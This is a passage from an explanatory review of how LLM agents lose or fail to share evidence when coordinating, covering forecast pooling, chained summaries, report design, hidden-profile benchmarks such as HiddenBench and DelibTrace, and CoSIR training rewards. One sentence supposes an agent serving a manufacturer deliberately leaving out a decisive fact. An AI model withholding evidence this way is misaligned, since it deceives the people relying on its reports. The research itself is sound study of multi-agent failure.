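The sum includes the shared evidence $n$ times, and the last term removes it $n-1$ times.

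One of Chu and Shen's tasks shows how large the effect can be. A machine is equally likely to be faulty or sound. Three agents see the result of the same inspection, which is right 75% of the time, and each also reads its own instrument, which is right 70% of the time. Suppose the inspection indicates a fault but all three instruments indicate a sound machine.

After the inspection alone, the odds of a fault are 3 to 1. An instrument that indicates a sound machine multiplies them by 3/7, so each agent has odds of 9 to 7 and reports a 56% chance of a fault. All three agents think the machine is probably faulty. A full-information reader would count the inspection once and each instrument once, and get odds of

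$$3 \times \left(\tfrac{3}{7}\right)^3 \approx 0.24,$$

or a 19% chance of a fault. The machine is probably sound, although no agent thinks so. The common ways of combining the three reports give very different results:

| Method | Chance of a fault |
|---|---|
| Average the three probabilities | 56% |
| Multiply the three odds | 68% |
| Multiply the odds, then divide by $3^2$ to remove the repeated inspection | 19% |

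A majority vote would also be wrong here, and the agents' unanimity would make the wrong answer look safe.

Over all possible readings with this inspection, the average loss was 0.638 nats without the correction and 0.398 with it. When Chu and Shen included versions with a useless inspection, the average loss was 0.560 for uncorrected multiplication, 0.514 for simple averaging, and 0.440 for the corrected formula, which is the best possible score. Both Qwen models gave exact probabilities for this task. Gemma got 8 of 96 wrong, so its combined predictions were slightly worse than the ideal.

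To apply the correction, the coordinator needs to know what the shared evidence implies on its own, which usually means asking for one more forecast. It also needs to know which evidence is shared. If only two of three agents have read a newspaper article, the formula will still count it twice. A list of each agent's sources would reveal the overlap, but the coordinator would still need to know how much the article influenced each forecast.

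Zhang and colleagues apply the same idea to multiple-choice questions. In their method, MA-PoP, several models each answer the same question five times. Another model compares each response with the options, and a small trained network turns the comparisons into probabilities. For each option, MA-PoP multiplies the probabilities from all the models, then chooses the option with the highest product. It assumes all options were equally likely at the start, so there is no shared forecast to remove.

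With five different models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, MA-PoP scored highest on all six sets of questions. It beat majority voting by about 3 to 12 percentage points, but its lead over the best alternative on each set was only 0.3 to 1.7 points. Blackwell's theorem does not explain this lead, because the theorem limits MA-PoP in the same way as voting and debate. MA-PoP's product equals the ideal answer only if the models' private information is conditionally independent. All five models see the same question, so their private information is whatever each learned in training. The results are therefore weak evidence about agents that have read different documents.

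Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their independence assumption is unlikely to hold in practice, and that the combined probabilities are overconfident when it fails. Suppose five models each give one of two options an 80% chance. Multiplying their odds of 4 to 1 gives $4^5$, or 1,024 to 1, which is a probability of 99.9%. If all five learned the answer from the same textbook, the right figure is still 80%. In this case the overconfidence doesn't change which option ranks first, so a test of accuracy would not reveal it. But a coordinator using the combined probability to decide whether to look for more evidence would stop much too early.

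### When the sender does not know what is needed

Many reports omit a fact because the agent that has it can't tell that anyone needs it. Chu and Shen test this with a lookup problem. One agent has a repair manual that lists 16 or 64 error codes and whether each one means the machine needs service. Another agent knows which code the machine is showing. Their messages can contain at most 64 tokens in total.

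When the agent with the manual had to send its report without knowing the code, it could fit about seven entries. These included the right one in 29 of 100 cases, and the coordinator had to guess in the others. Overall, the coordinator got 74 of 100 right. When the agent with the code shared it first, the other agent could send just the relevant entry, and both Qwen models answered all 100 correctly. When everyone knew the code from the start, both procedures got all 100 right.

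In this test, a fixed program chose the entries for the one-way reports. Language models that chose the entries themselves did worse, with 66 and 69 correct answers, because they sent only 2.8 and 4.9 entries on average, although there was room for more. Each extra entry would have raised the chance of including the right one.

Asking first saves a lot of communication in theory. With 64 codes, six bits are enough to name the code and one bit is enough to answer. For its report to be reliable for every code, an agent that doesn't know the code must send a number of bits proportional to the length of the manual.

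But for manuals of this size, a more compact format worked just as well. When the program wrote the entries as hexadecimal digits, each covering four entries, the whole 64-entry manual and the code took 28 to 33 tokens. The coordinator then answered all 50 sampled cases correctly without asking the other agent any questions.

However, compact reports can be harder to read. A manual with 1,024 entries fitted within 256 tokens, and the 27-billion-parameter model received all of it in each of 25 cases but still answered three wrong. With a reasoning limit of 32,768 tokens instead of 4,096, it answered all 25 correctly from the same messages. Asking first also produced 25 correct answers, and the agents sent one another only 28 tokens per case, but it used about eight times as much total computation as reading the compact manual with the 4,096-token limit.

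Asking first also fails if the agents don't follow the procedure. Gemma left the code out of its message in 32 of 50 exchanges and got 35 answers right, compared with 37 for the one-way reports. Gemma answered correctly in all 16 cases where the coordinator received both the code and the right entry.

The agents in this problem at least know what kind of fact matters. In the hospital's case, the coordinator would have reason to ask the accounts agent where the manufacturer makes its pumps only after learning that the certificate is limited to Lyon. If the certificates agent has shortened this to "valid certificate", the coordinator has no reason to ask.

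Coordinators can lose information in the same way when they write instructions. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), models build AI agents and can pass coding work to a subagent that sees only the instructions in each request. In 29 of 292 builds, the coordinator knew the name of a required data field but never told the subagent. On the compliance-review task, where most of these cases occurred, the affected builds averaged 0.18 and the rest averaged 0.44. The two strongest models, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, never made this omission.

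### Reports written from other reports

A large group may pass evidence through several layers, with one agent summarising the summaries of others. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, show in the March version of their paper how the losses add up. If $M_0$ is the original evidence and each later message $M_k$ depends only on the message before it, then the information lost after $L$ steps is

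$$I(Y;M_0) - I(Y;M_L) = \sum_{k=1}^{L} I(Y; M_{k-1} \mid M_k).$$

No term in the sum is negative, so a later summary can't recover what an earlier one left out. A long chain isn't necessarily bad, though, because a step that preserves everything relevant to the answer adds no loss.

In the experiment that accompanies this result, GPT-4.1 mini alone answered 90.7% of 200 multiple-choice questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 41.2% in a chain of two agents and to 22.5% in a chain of five, slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing. These figures exaggerate the danger of ordinary summaries. In the prompts for the three-agent chain, the first agent had to analyse the question without answering it. Later agents never saw the question, which may explain much of the drop in accuracy.

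On 50 of the questions, a three-agent chain that passed on a probability for each option scored 75.2%, compared with 58.1% for one that passed on prose. This doesn't show that probabilities make better reports in general. The first agent in the probability chain had all the evidence, so it had in effect already answered the question and only needed to pass on its choice. The agents with the connectors each had only half the evidence.

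Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, gives a better test of repeated summaries. Liu built 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one design, a single agent played a game eight times and kept the full record. In the other, eight agents played once each, and each received only a note of up to 300 characters from the previous player. Agents in both designs faced the same situations in the same order. A note of that length could hold enough information to win, since the designer of each game had written one that let even the weakest model win almost every time.

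All six models learned less in the chain. After eight games, the chain performed about as well as the single agent had after four. Between 19% and 48% of what a model gained from its full history was lost in the notes. To separate the possible causes, Liu first gave each new agent the complete record. It then did as well as the single agent, so changing agents did not itself reduce learning. When each new agent instead received a short note whose writer could read all the earlier records, the stronger models recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games where it had been largest. For GPT-6.1 Sol, these notes contained 47% of a game's rules, compared with 24% for the ordinary notes.

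Most of the loss therefore came from writing summaries of summaries, and the rest came from the length limit. Asking the writers to record their evidence or keep a list of open questions made little difference. A rule might become clear only after several games, so a player who had seen one game did not know which details would later reveal it. The accounts agent has the same difficulty with the note about Gdańsk. A coordinator that updates its conclusion in several rounds should go back to the agents' original reports each time, and to the documents where possible, instead of revising its last summary.

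### Reports that leave different amounts of rereading

Going back to the documents takes time and money, so a coordinator needs reports that make this quick and inexpensive. The October version of the paper by Ao and colleagues addresses this problem. In it, each agent has its own record, the reports are limited in size, and the coordinator can spend resources to consult the records before it decides. The March version focuses on how much agents' messages distort evidence that they all share.

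Their main example is a service centre with twelve appointments and enough staff for eleven. To serve everyone, the coordinator needs the name of one outside provider who can take an appointment. A separate record for each appointment lists the providers who could take it. The agent that reads a record can send only yes or no. It could report whether one particular provider is available, or whether any provider is. Both reports are equally short and can be accurate.

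Suppose, with invented figures, that twelve agents each hold a record listing four providers, and that each provider has a 5% chance of being available, independently of the others. If each agent reports whether one named provider is available, there is a 46% chance that at least one says yes, and the coordinator can then finish the plan without reading any records. If they all say no, it must search the records for another available provider, and it may have to read all twelve. Across both cases, it reads about 3.2 records on average. If each agent instead reports whether *any* of its providers is available, a yes doesn't give the coordinator a name, so it must read one of the records where the answer was yes. If all twelve answers are no, it knows without reading any records that no plan will work. On average it reads 0.9 records.

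Reports that most often let the coordinator finish at once can thus leave more work overall. Ao and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how many times more work they can leave. They also prove that, for a broad class of allocation problems, the best design needs only two forms of report. One form names an available resource whenever possible, and the other shows whether there is any resource. The proof assumes that the records are independent and that the resources within a record are interchangeable. Even agents with identical kinds of records may do best when some are told to use one form and some the other. The researchers checked 207,632 possible designs for small problems, and the best ones matched the theory's predictions.

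A second problem in the paper shows that agents should sometimes report different parts of their information. Suppose two providers each have one free slot, numbered from 00 to 99, and the coordinator needs to know whether the two slots match. Each provider's agent may report one digit, after which the coordinator can ask either agent yes-or-no questions such as "is your slot 47?" If both agents report the first digit and the digits agree, ten slots are still possible, and the coordinator may need ten questions. If one agent reports the first digit and the other reports the last, only one slot could match, and the coordinator never needs more than two questions.

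Mixed reports have this advantage in the worst case. If the slots are random and independent, the first digits differ nine times out of ten, which settles the question at once. Reporting both first digits then leaves fewer than 0.7 questions on average, while reporting a first and a last digit leaves 1.1. A coordinator with a strict deadline might prefer the mixed reports, and one that handles thousands of cases might prefer two first digits.

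In every version of the problem, the coordinator needs to know when it can stop reading. Let $H$ be everything it has received so far, $\mathcal{S}(H)$ the set of situations that are still possible, and $\mathcal{A}^*(x)$ the set of actions that would be right in situation $x$. According to Ao and colleagues, the coordinator can guarantee a right decision without further reading if, and only if,

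$$\bigcap_{x \in \mathcal{S}(H)} \mathcal{A}^*(x) \neq \varnothing.$$

For the reports to be enough to decide on, at least one action must be right in every situation they allow, even if the coordinator doesn't know which situation is real. If the hospital learns that the pump manufacturer is bankrupt, it can refuse the pumps without reading the safety certificate, because refusing is right whatever the certificate covers. If it learns only that the manufacturer is solvent and has "a valid safety certificate", buying is right if the certificate covers the pumps now on sale and waiting is right if it doesn't, so the coordinator has to read the certificate.

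Another agent reviewing the same reports can correct mistakes in how the coordinator used them, but it can't rule out any situation that the reports leave open. In one of the October experiments, reviewing plans with the reports alone led to the right decision in five eighths of the cases, and letting the reviewer return to the records raised this to all of them.

The guarantee depends on accurate reports, records that don't change and a complete list of possible situations. Chu and Shen likewise use artificial tasks with known probabilities, and leave less structured ones, such as the hidden profiles in HiddenBench, to later work. For an open question such as whether to buy the pumps, some conceivable document could almost always reverse the decision, so a coordinator that applied the stopping condition literally would almost never stop. It can still use a weaker version and check which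 plausible readings of each report would change its decision. For the phrase "a valid safety certificate", one such reading is that the certificate covers only some of the pumps, which the coordinator can check by reading a single page.

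## What agents leave unsaid in discussion

A coordinator can let the agents discuss the question instead of collecting one report from each. This should help with facts whose importance no agent can judge alone. If the certificates agent mentions Lyon, the accounts agent has a reason to bring up Gdańsk. But one of them has to mention its fact first, and psychologists have known since the 1980s that people in groups often don't mention such facts.

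### Why people discuss what everyone already knows

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C had four of each. In one version of the experiment, every student read everything. In another, each student read two of A's good points and all four bad ones, and all four of B's good points and one bad one. B therefore looked better than A to each student, although the four of them together had the full profiles.

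According to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, groups chose candidate A 83% of the time when every member had read all the information. When the information was divided among members, groups tended to choose the candidate who had the most support before discussion. The students' recall afterwards suggested that discussion had mostly preserved their distorted views of the candidates.

Stasser and Titus give two reasons why members leave facts unsaid. First, a fact is more likely to come up when more members know it. If each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact he or she knows, a fact that only one member knows has a 30% chance of coming up, while a fact that all four members know has a 76% chance ($1 - 0.7^4$). Second, people tend to recall and mention facts that support the option they already prefer, partly because they expect one another to argue for a side. In a hidden profile, both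 tendencies favour the wrong answer.

*‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) summarises a meta-analysis of 65 such studies by Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012). Groups that mentioned more of their private information made better decisions, with a correlation of 0.56. The share of discussion spent on private information correlated more weakly with decision quality (0.25). This suggests that a group benefits more from mentioning every private fact once than from discussing a few at length, though correlations alone can't prove it. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports another finding from the same meta-analysis, that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when every member had all the information.

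In the experiment in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, most groups chose the worse option even though their members all wanted the same thing and earned money for a good choice. The order of discussion matters more than conflicting interests. In a 2010 experiment that Nicholson and colleagues describe, 40% of groups found the right answer when they exchanged facts before preferences, compared with 7% when they exchanged preferences first. Another study in their review estimated that almost half of human groups would still fail after exchanging every fact, because people interpret new facts in light of the option they already prefer.

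### Hidden profiles for language models

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces HiddenBench, a test built from 65 hidden profiles. In one of them, four leaders of a mountain village must decide where to evacuate the villagers after heavy rain. All four know that a bridge leads to West City, a tunnel to East Town, and a driveway and walking trails to North Hill. They also know that West City has hotels with supplies, East Town offers shelter and volunteers, North Hill has only a school with little privacy, and a mudslide has blocked North Hill's walking trails. Based on these seven facts, North Hill looks like the worst choice.

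Each agent also has one private fact. The first knows that the river is just below the bridge, which might sound reassuring. The second knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Together, these facts mean the bridge will soon be under water. The third agent knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a massive fire has blocked the truck. Together, these facts mean nobody can get through the tunnel. The villagers can still drive to North Hill, because the mudslide covers only the walking trails. The group therefore needs all four private facts to rule out both attractive options.

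The agents vote, discuss and vote again. They are instructed to write messages of one or two sentences and aren't told that the others have different information. The score is the average share of agents that vote correctly.

Li and colleagues wrote three of the tasks themselves and adapted five from psychology experiments. GPT-4.1 wrote 200 more, and they kept the 57 that GPT-4.1 agents solved at least 80% of the time when given all the facts and at most 20% of the time when given only their own part. So if a group fails one of these tasks, the reason is unlikely to be that the question was too hard.

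Across 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, agents voted correctly 30.1% of the time after discussing divided evidence, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. Most tasks have three options and a few have four, so the average group did slightly worse than random guessing, which would score about 33%.

The models varied greatly. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 67% after discussion and 98% with all the facts. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning had the largest gap between these two scores, at 75 percentage points. Discussion didn't help GPT-5 Nano at all. A model's ability to solve the tasks alone did not reliably predict how well it would do in a group.

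Li and colleagues also gave their three original tasks to 24 groups of four people. With all the facts, 60% of people answered correctly before any discussion, compared with 73% of GPT-4.1 agents. After discussing divided evidence, 39% of people and 23% of agents answered correctly, a drop of 21 percentage points for people and 50 for agents.

### Finding where the discussion fails

Li and colleagues changed the discussion in several ways to find out what was going wrong. The table shows their results for GPT-4.1 on the three original tasks.

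| Version | Correct votes |
|---|---|
| Standard discussion, 15 rounds | 23.3% |
| 5 rounds | 10.8% |
| 10 rounds | 20.0% |
| 20 rounds | 13.3% |
| Agents told that their information differs | 36.7% |
| Agents told to share everything | 46.7% |
| One dissenting agent and three ordinary ones | 49.2% |
| Four dissenting agents | 37.5% |
| A secretary summarises the discussion each round | 10.0% |
| Every agent must first disclose all its facts | 96.7% |
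| Single agent with all the facts, no discussion | 73.3% |

The secretary's summaries didn't help, though they should have if the agents had mentioned the decisive facts and then forgotten them. When each agent had to state all its facts before the discussion, almost every vote was correct. GPT-4.1 agents can therefore use the evidence in these tasks once they have it, but they fail because they don't disclose it to each other.

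It is less clear why agents leave facts out. They may partly be obeying a length limit, since an agent in the evacuation task has eight facts and the standard instructions allow it only one or two sentences. They might also be unable to tell which facts matter, since the instruction to share everything doubled the score but most votes were still wrong.

More discussion doesn't reliably solve the problem. The score was highest with 15 rounds, but the differences between 10, 15 and 20 rounds could be due to chance. None of these scores came near that of the single informed agent. The Psychologist reports a meta-analysis of 72 studies of people, in which groups that talked more tended to share less of their private information.

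The dissenting agent seems to help a great deal, but the tasks favour dissent. In a hidden profile, the popular answer is always wrong, so an agent told to disagree will often reject it without having any evidence against it. Before the discussion, ordinary agents were right less than 1% of the time, while groups of four dissenters were already right 34% of the time. Discussion added only 3 points to the dissenters' score. With a single dissenter it added 39 points, compared with 23 in the standard version, so one dissenter probably does help a group bring out its evidence. A fair test would also include tasks where the popular answer is right, to show how often a dissenter talks a group out of it.

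Larger groups gained less from discussion in most of the comparisons:

| Agents | Tasks | Gain from discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 0.348 |
| 4 | 58 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.064 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.197 |
| 7 | 5 | 0.006 |

A gain of 0.348 means that the share of correct votes rose by 34.8 percentage points. Li and colleagues conclude that failures get worse as groups grow. But they gave each group size different tasks, with only five tasks for each of the three largest sizes, and groups of six did much better than groups of five.

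The design of the tasks might also explain the decline. Each agent has one private fact, and the instructions for writing new tasks required every private fact to be necessary. If each fact has a 70% chance of being mentioned, independently of the others, all of them are mentioned 34% of the time with three agents and 8% of the time with seven. If this explains the decline, larger groups do worse because the answer depends on more separated facts, and adding agents that hold copies of the same facts might do no harm.

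Forced disclosure scored 97% and the single informed agent only 73%, which is surprising because an ideal reader of all the evidence could not do worse than a group. But the two conditions differ in more than who held the facts. The single agent voted at once, while the group discussed the facts first and could correct mistakes. The best comparison would be a group whose members all start with every fact and then discuss them. The gap could also come from one task. The single agent would score 73% if it always solved two of the three tasks and solved the third only 20% of the time.

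These tests used only three tasks and one model from 2025, so they can support conclusions only about very large differences, such as 10% versus 97%. They can't establish the best number of rounds, how much a dissenter would help in other tasks, or how newer models behave.

### Newer models and a simpler puzzle

At least one newer model fails in much the same way. In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) ran all 65 HiddenBench tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with thinking mode off. After two rounds of discussion, the majority vote was correct in 24.6% of cases, whereas the model was right 89.7% of the time when it received all the facts.

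A program that searched the agents' messages found only 1.7% of the private facts stated in full. It would have missed paraphrases, so the agents may have disclosed more. But what they disclosed was of little use. When Imel and colleagues gave the model a complete transcript of the discussion, it answered correctly 25.6% of the time, compared with 35.9% when it saw only the question and the options. The transcript lowered accuracy because it consisted largely of arguments for the wrong answer.

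Groups of agents can avoid this failure. In Anthropic's hidden-profile tests, groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents usually chose correctly, though groups of the other models usually did not.

Some models from 2025 could already share all their evidence when the task made the need obvious. *AsymPuzl* (Cadet, Koh and Chin, 2025) gave two agents a puzzle in which each position holds a coloured shape. One agent, Alice, knows only the order of the shapes, and the other, Bob, knows only each shape's colour. With five pieces, Alice would have to guess among 120 ways of assigning the colours if Bob told her nothing.

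GPT-5 and Claude 4.0 solved all 30 puzzles at every size from three to 20 pieces, usually by sending each other everything in the first two turns. Older models tended to send one piece of information at a time. When the agents also learned which of them had finished, GPT-4o solved 80% of the five-piece puzzles but 17% of those with 20 pieces. A single GPT-4o agent with all the information solved every puzzle. Agents running GPT-3.5 Turbo or a small Llama model often ignored each other's messages and never solved a puzzle together.

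GPT-5 did perfectly in AsymPuzl, while its minimal-reasoning version had the largest gap in HiddenBench. The difference in reasoning effort may explain part of this, but the tasks also differ greatly. In AsymPuzl, the instructions tell each agent what the other knows and what it lacks. Every fact is of the same kind and clearly necessary, and there is no tempting wrong answer for the agents to agree on. In HiddenBench, the agents have to work out for themselves that anything is missing. The hospital's agents must do this too, since no one has told the accounts agent that someone else needs to know where the factory is.

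Even in AsymPuzl, some agents shared no information in early trials, possibly because they assumed their partner could see the changes they made to their own copy of the puzzle. Cadet and colleagues rewrote the instructions to say that the partner would see only the message.

### Facts that disappear during a discussion

Agents can also mention a fact and drop it later. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) introduce DelibTrace, a method that tracks individual facts through a discussion. They used 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 news stories, each with a yes-or-no question such as "Is the author wrong?" GPT-5 split each one into short factual statements and marked some as critical, meaning that leaving them out could change how someone understands or judges the case. Dilemmas and news stories both had about eight critical facts on average.

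Each agent received some of the facts and an assigned answer, yes or no. Its first message had to include all its facts. In each of three further rounds, the agent read messages from other agents and wrote a new paragraph with its updated view. GPT-5 then checked which facts appeared in each paragraph.

A critical fact counted as lost if no agent still stated it after a round. After three rounds on the news stories, GPT-4.1 agents had lost 68% of the critical facts when every agent could read all the messages, and about 72% when each could read only its neighbours'. On the moral dilemmas, they lost between 54% and 65%. Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 agents lost only 22% to 38% across both sets. Meanwhile, the agents' answers became more alike.

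Wan and colleagues also report that individual agents lost 60% to 85% of their own critical facts, but this measure exaggerates the loss. It divides the number of facts an agent both received and still states by the number it either received or now states. An agent that keeps its four original facts and adds four from others therefore scores only 50%, although it has forgotten nothing.

A fact may be missing from the latest messages because nobody saw a reason to repeat it. In an ordinary conversation, the person who mentioned it would still remember it, but DelibTrace agents have no such memory. In each new round, an agent sees its own previous message and those of the others, but not the facts it started with. Once every agent has left a fact out, none of them can read it any more. The discussion does lose facts, but this depends on the design. Cadet and colleagues showed their agents the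 original clues again on every turn, and a coordinator that lets agents reread their documents could recover the missing facts.

A fact can also affect the conclusion after agents stop mentioning it. An agent might change its answer in the first round because of a fact and never mention that fact again. DelibTrace would count the fact as lost, even though it had an effect. A researcher could test for such an effect by removing the fact before the discussion and checking whether the final answer changes.

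In one follow-up test, GPT-4.1 agents rewrote their own messages three times without reading anyone else's. They lost only 19% of the critical facts about the news stories, compared with 68% in a full discussion, so most of the loss comes from reading and answering other agents. One likely reason is that an agent has to fit both its own facts and its replies to the others into a single paragraph, and must leave something out. GPT-4.1 also tends to write briefly. When Wan and colleagues asked for short descriptions of news articles, it wrote 87 words on average, compared with 133 for Qwen and 146 for Gemini.

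When Wan and colleagues told the agents to be stubborn, the agents disagreed for longer but lost nearly as many facts, so agreement doesn't seem to cause the loss. The researchers had assigned the agents their starting answers, and agreement may have grown because some agents returned to the answer their model favoured from the start. In 59% to 76% of cases, the majority answer after discussion matched the one the same model gives when asked directly, compared with about half expected by chance.

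Groups that mixed GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 60% of the critical facts about news stories, compared with 36% for groups made up of three GPT versions. Much of this advantage probably came from including models that lose fewer facts, rather than from diversity itself. When all agents could read each other's messages, groups of only GPT-4.1, only Gemini and only Qwen kept 32%, 65% and 72%, an average of 56%.

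Wan and colleagues asked GPT-5 whether the surviving facts would seriously mislead a reader about the original story. GPT-5 judged that they would in 31% of the moral dilemmas and 34% of the news stories after the first round, and in 65% and 58% after the third. The surviving facts also tended to be more general than the lost ones. This is good evidence that the final messages are a poor record of the case, although GPT-5 both chose the facts and judged the result.

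The evidence that this loss leads to wrong answers is weaker. Wan and colleagues gave groups of agents dilemmas on which almost all people agree, and the groups got 19.2% wrong. A single model given the full story had judged all of these dilemmas correctly, but the researchers had removed every case it got wrong, so the comparison could only favour it. The agents also began with partial evidence and assigned answers, either of which could have caused errors even if no fact had disappeared.

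Missing facts can leave a group unable to correct a falsehood. In a further test, one agent received a false claim about a news story, while the others together had the facts to refute it. After the discussion, 37% of the honest agents repeated the claim in their conclusions. GPT-4.1 had identified all of these false claims when it could read the whole article.

### What to keep from a discussion

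When a discussion is too long for the coordinator to read, another program has to decide which parts to pass on. Imel and colleagues tested two simple rules for doing this. One keeps the facts that the fewest agents mentioned, because groups usually neglect private evidence. The other keeps the facts that bear on the criteria for the decision.

The first test used HiddenBench with scripted discussions in which the agents stated every fact. When only about 60% of the text could be kept, the rule that kept the rarest facts led a small Qwen model to the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 51% for an ordinary summary of the evidence. This result was almost guaranteed, because in HiddenBench the private facts point to the right answer and the shared ones to a wrong one. The same model was right 91% of the time when it received only the private facts, about 70% when it received all of them,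 and 6% when it received only the shared ones.

Imel and colleagues therefore built a second test, CrossProfile, in which the useful facts are sometimes private and sometimes shared. Each of its 60 cases has five facts that support the right choice, three "decoys" that are true and relevant but favour a competitor, and four irrelevant facts. In one case, a hospital has to choose a supplier of scanners on price, electrical safety and speed of repair. One decoy is that the competitor has passed every electrical safety inspection, and one supporting fact is that it took nine days to answer urgent repair calls.

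The table shows how often the small Qwen model chose correctly. In both of the first two rows, the irrelevant facts are private.

| Who holds the facts | Rarest facts first | Relevant facts first | Random choice | All facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support private, decoys shared | 97% | 74% | 54% | 54% |
| Support shared, decoys private | 22% | 67% | 76% | 91% |
| Average of all eight arrangements | 64% | 73% | 65% | 73% |

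Keeping the rarest facts works very well when those facts are useful but very badly when they are misleading, and on average it is no better than choosing at random. Keeping the relevant facts is safer, but it lets misleading facts through because they are relevant too. Even when the researchers marked the relevant facts perfectly, this rule did much worse than the rarest-first rule did when the rarest facts were useful.

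The balance of the facts each rule kept explained most of these differences. When those facts favoured the competitor by two, Qwen was correct 14% of the time. When they favoured the right supplier by at least four, it was correct 96% of the time. This result depends on CrossProfile's definition of a correct answer, which adds one point for each favourable fact and subtracts one for each unfavourable fact. Complements such as the note about Gdańsk and the certificate for Lyon can't be scored this way. A summary that keeps the certificate and drops the note would look favourable to the manufacturer, and counting good and bad points wouldn't reveal the problem.

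Qwen's low score in the first row when it received all the facts is surprising, since those facts favour the right supplier by two points in every arrangement. The score was low partly because a label in front of each fact listed the agents who had stated it, and Qwen gave extra weight to facts with several names, as people do with information that many members of a group hold. When Imel and colleagues removed the labels, Qwen's score in this arrangement rose by 14 points, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's rose from 73% to 97%. Shuffling the labels among the facts helped Qwen almost as much as removing them.

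If several agents have independently observed the same thing, their agreement is good evidence and the labels are useful. But CrossProfile gave all four agents the same sentence. A coordinator that records who stated a fact should therefore also record where each agent found it, so that three agents quoting the manufacturer's brochure count as one source.

When the agents discussed the HiddenBench tasks freely, they seldom mentioned the decisive facts, so keeping the rarest facts was not detectably better than an ordinary summary. When the agents were asked to state their evidence before recommending an option, a small Llama model that read the full transcript was right 56% of the time, up from 31%. Qwen's score rose from 30% to 36%, which could be chance.

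## Getting agents to disclose and to ask

Making every agent state all its facts before the discussion nearly solved the hidden-profile tasks, but each agent had only a few sentences to share. An agent that has read 200 pages must choose what to pass on, and the others must ask for what they lack. Researchers have tried to improve both skills by training the agents or by adding a program that decides who speaks next. These methods assume that all the agents are trying to find the right answer, but an agent working for the pump manufacturer might leave out the note about Gdańsk on purpose.

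### Rewards for useful messages

The simplest way to train a group of agents is to reward it when its final answer is right, but this doesn't show which messages helped. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents CoSIR, a method that rewards individual messages instead. It uses an artificial task in which a program can calculate what each message is worth.

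A table rates four options on five attributes, with −1 for poor, 0 for average and +1 for good. The option with the highest total is the best. Two to four agents each see part of the table, and in 45% of the tasks the shared ratings favour a wrong option, as in a hidden profile. The agents take turns writing ordinary messages, in which they can report ratings and ask for one they lack. Software then extracts the ratings and requests from the text.

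Another program, the *Bayesian evaluator*, calculates how likely each option is to be the best, given the ratings that a particular agent has seen or heard. It starts with every possible table that has a single best option, treats them all as equally likely, and discards those that conflict with the agent's ratings. The probability $P(y \mid K_i)$ is the share of the remaining tables in which option $y$ is best, where $K_i$ is everything agent $i$ has seen or heard. If $y^*$ is the option that really is best, the *team surprisal* of $n$ agents is

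$$\Phi(K) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 P(y^* \mid K_i).$$

The team surprisal is zero only when every agent has enough evidence to be certain of the right answer. The value of a message is how much it lowers the team surprisal.

Suppose only one of three agents knows that option A has a good safety rating. If telling the other two raises the probability each assigns to the correct option from 1/4 to 1/2, their surprisal falls by one bit each, so the message is worth two bits. Repeating the rating to agents that already know it is worth zero bits.

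The evaluator can recognise complements because it makes a separate calculation for each listener. In the closed-box example, where the question is whether two coins match, telling Bob how the penny landed is worth one bit because he has seen the quarter, but telling a coordinator who has seen neither coin is worth nothing yet.

CoSIR rewards an agent for three things:

- **Sharing.** The agent earns the value of the ratings it reports, provided they are correct and it actually saw or heard them. Invented ratings bring a penalty. Each listener misses a message 30% of the time, so CoSIR multiplies the value by 0.7, and it deducts 0.01 per rating to discourage repetition. The two-bit message therefore earns 1.39.
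- **Requesting.** The agent earns the value that a truthful reply would have, whether or not a reply comes. Asking for option A's safety rating could thus also be worth two bits. The reward is smaller if the agent that has the rating may not get another turn.
- **Using.** Each agent privately chooses an option and adds up the ratings it has. It earns more for an option that its evidence makes probable, even if that option is wrong, and for correct totals.

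A true rating can temporarily make the right option look worse, for example if the best option is poor on one attribute. CoSIR gives such a rating a value of zero instead of a negative one, so an agent that reports it loses only 0.01. The agents don't know which option is best when they speak, but under the evaluator's assumptions a new rating lowers a listener's surprisal on average. They can therefore learn that reporting new ratings usually benefits them.

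During training, one model plays all the agents. At each turn it writes 16 alternative messages, and the system scores them all, then picks one at random to continue the discussion. Chen and colleagues trained three small models this way and tested them on seven unfamiliar tasks. For comparison, they also trained each model by rewarding only the group's final result.

| Model and training | HiddenBench | SplitQA | Average of seven tasks |
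|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no extra training | 64.2% | 57.5% | 50.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, final result only | 67.3% | 57.5% | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, CoSIR | 75.0% | 60.0% | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, no extra training | 64.6% | 57.5% | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, final result only | 66.5% | 57.1% | 47.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, CoSIR | 71.9% | 57.9% | 51.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B, no extra training | 33.9% | 20.0% | 29.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B, final result only | 41.2% | 17.9% | 30.2 |
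| Gemma-3-4B, CoSIR | 40.0% | 28.2% | 33.7 |

CoSIR raised every model's average score on every task, but some of the gains are smaller than the usual variation between runs. Its overall gains of 3.5 to 4.6 points are modest, though well above the 0.2 to 1.6 points from rewarding only the final result. The agents practised only on tables of ratings but also improved on questions in ordinary prose, which suggests that they learned some habits that carry over to other kinds of task.

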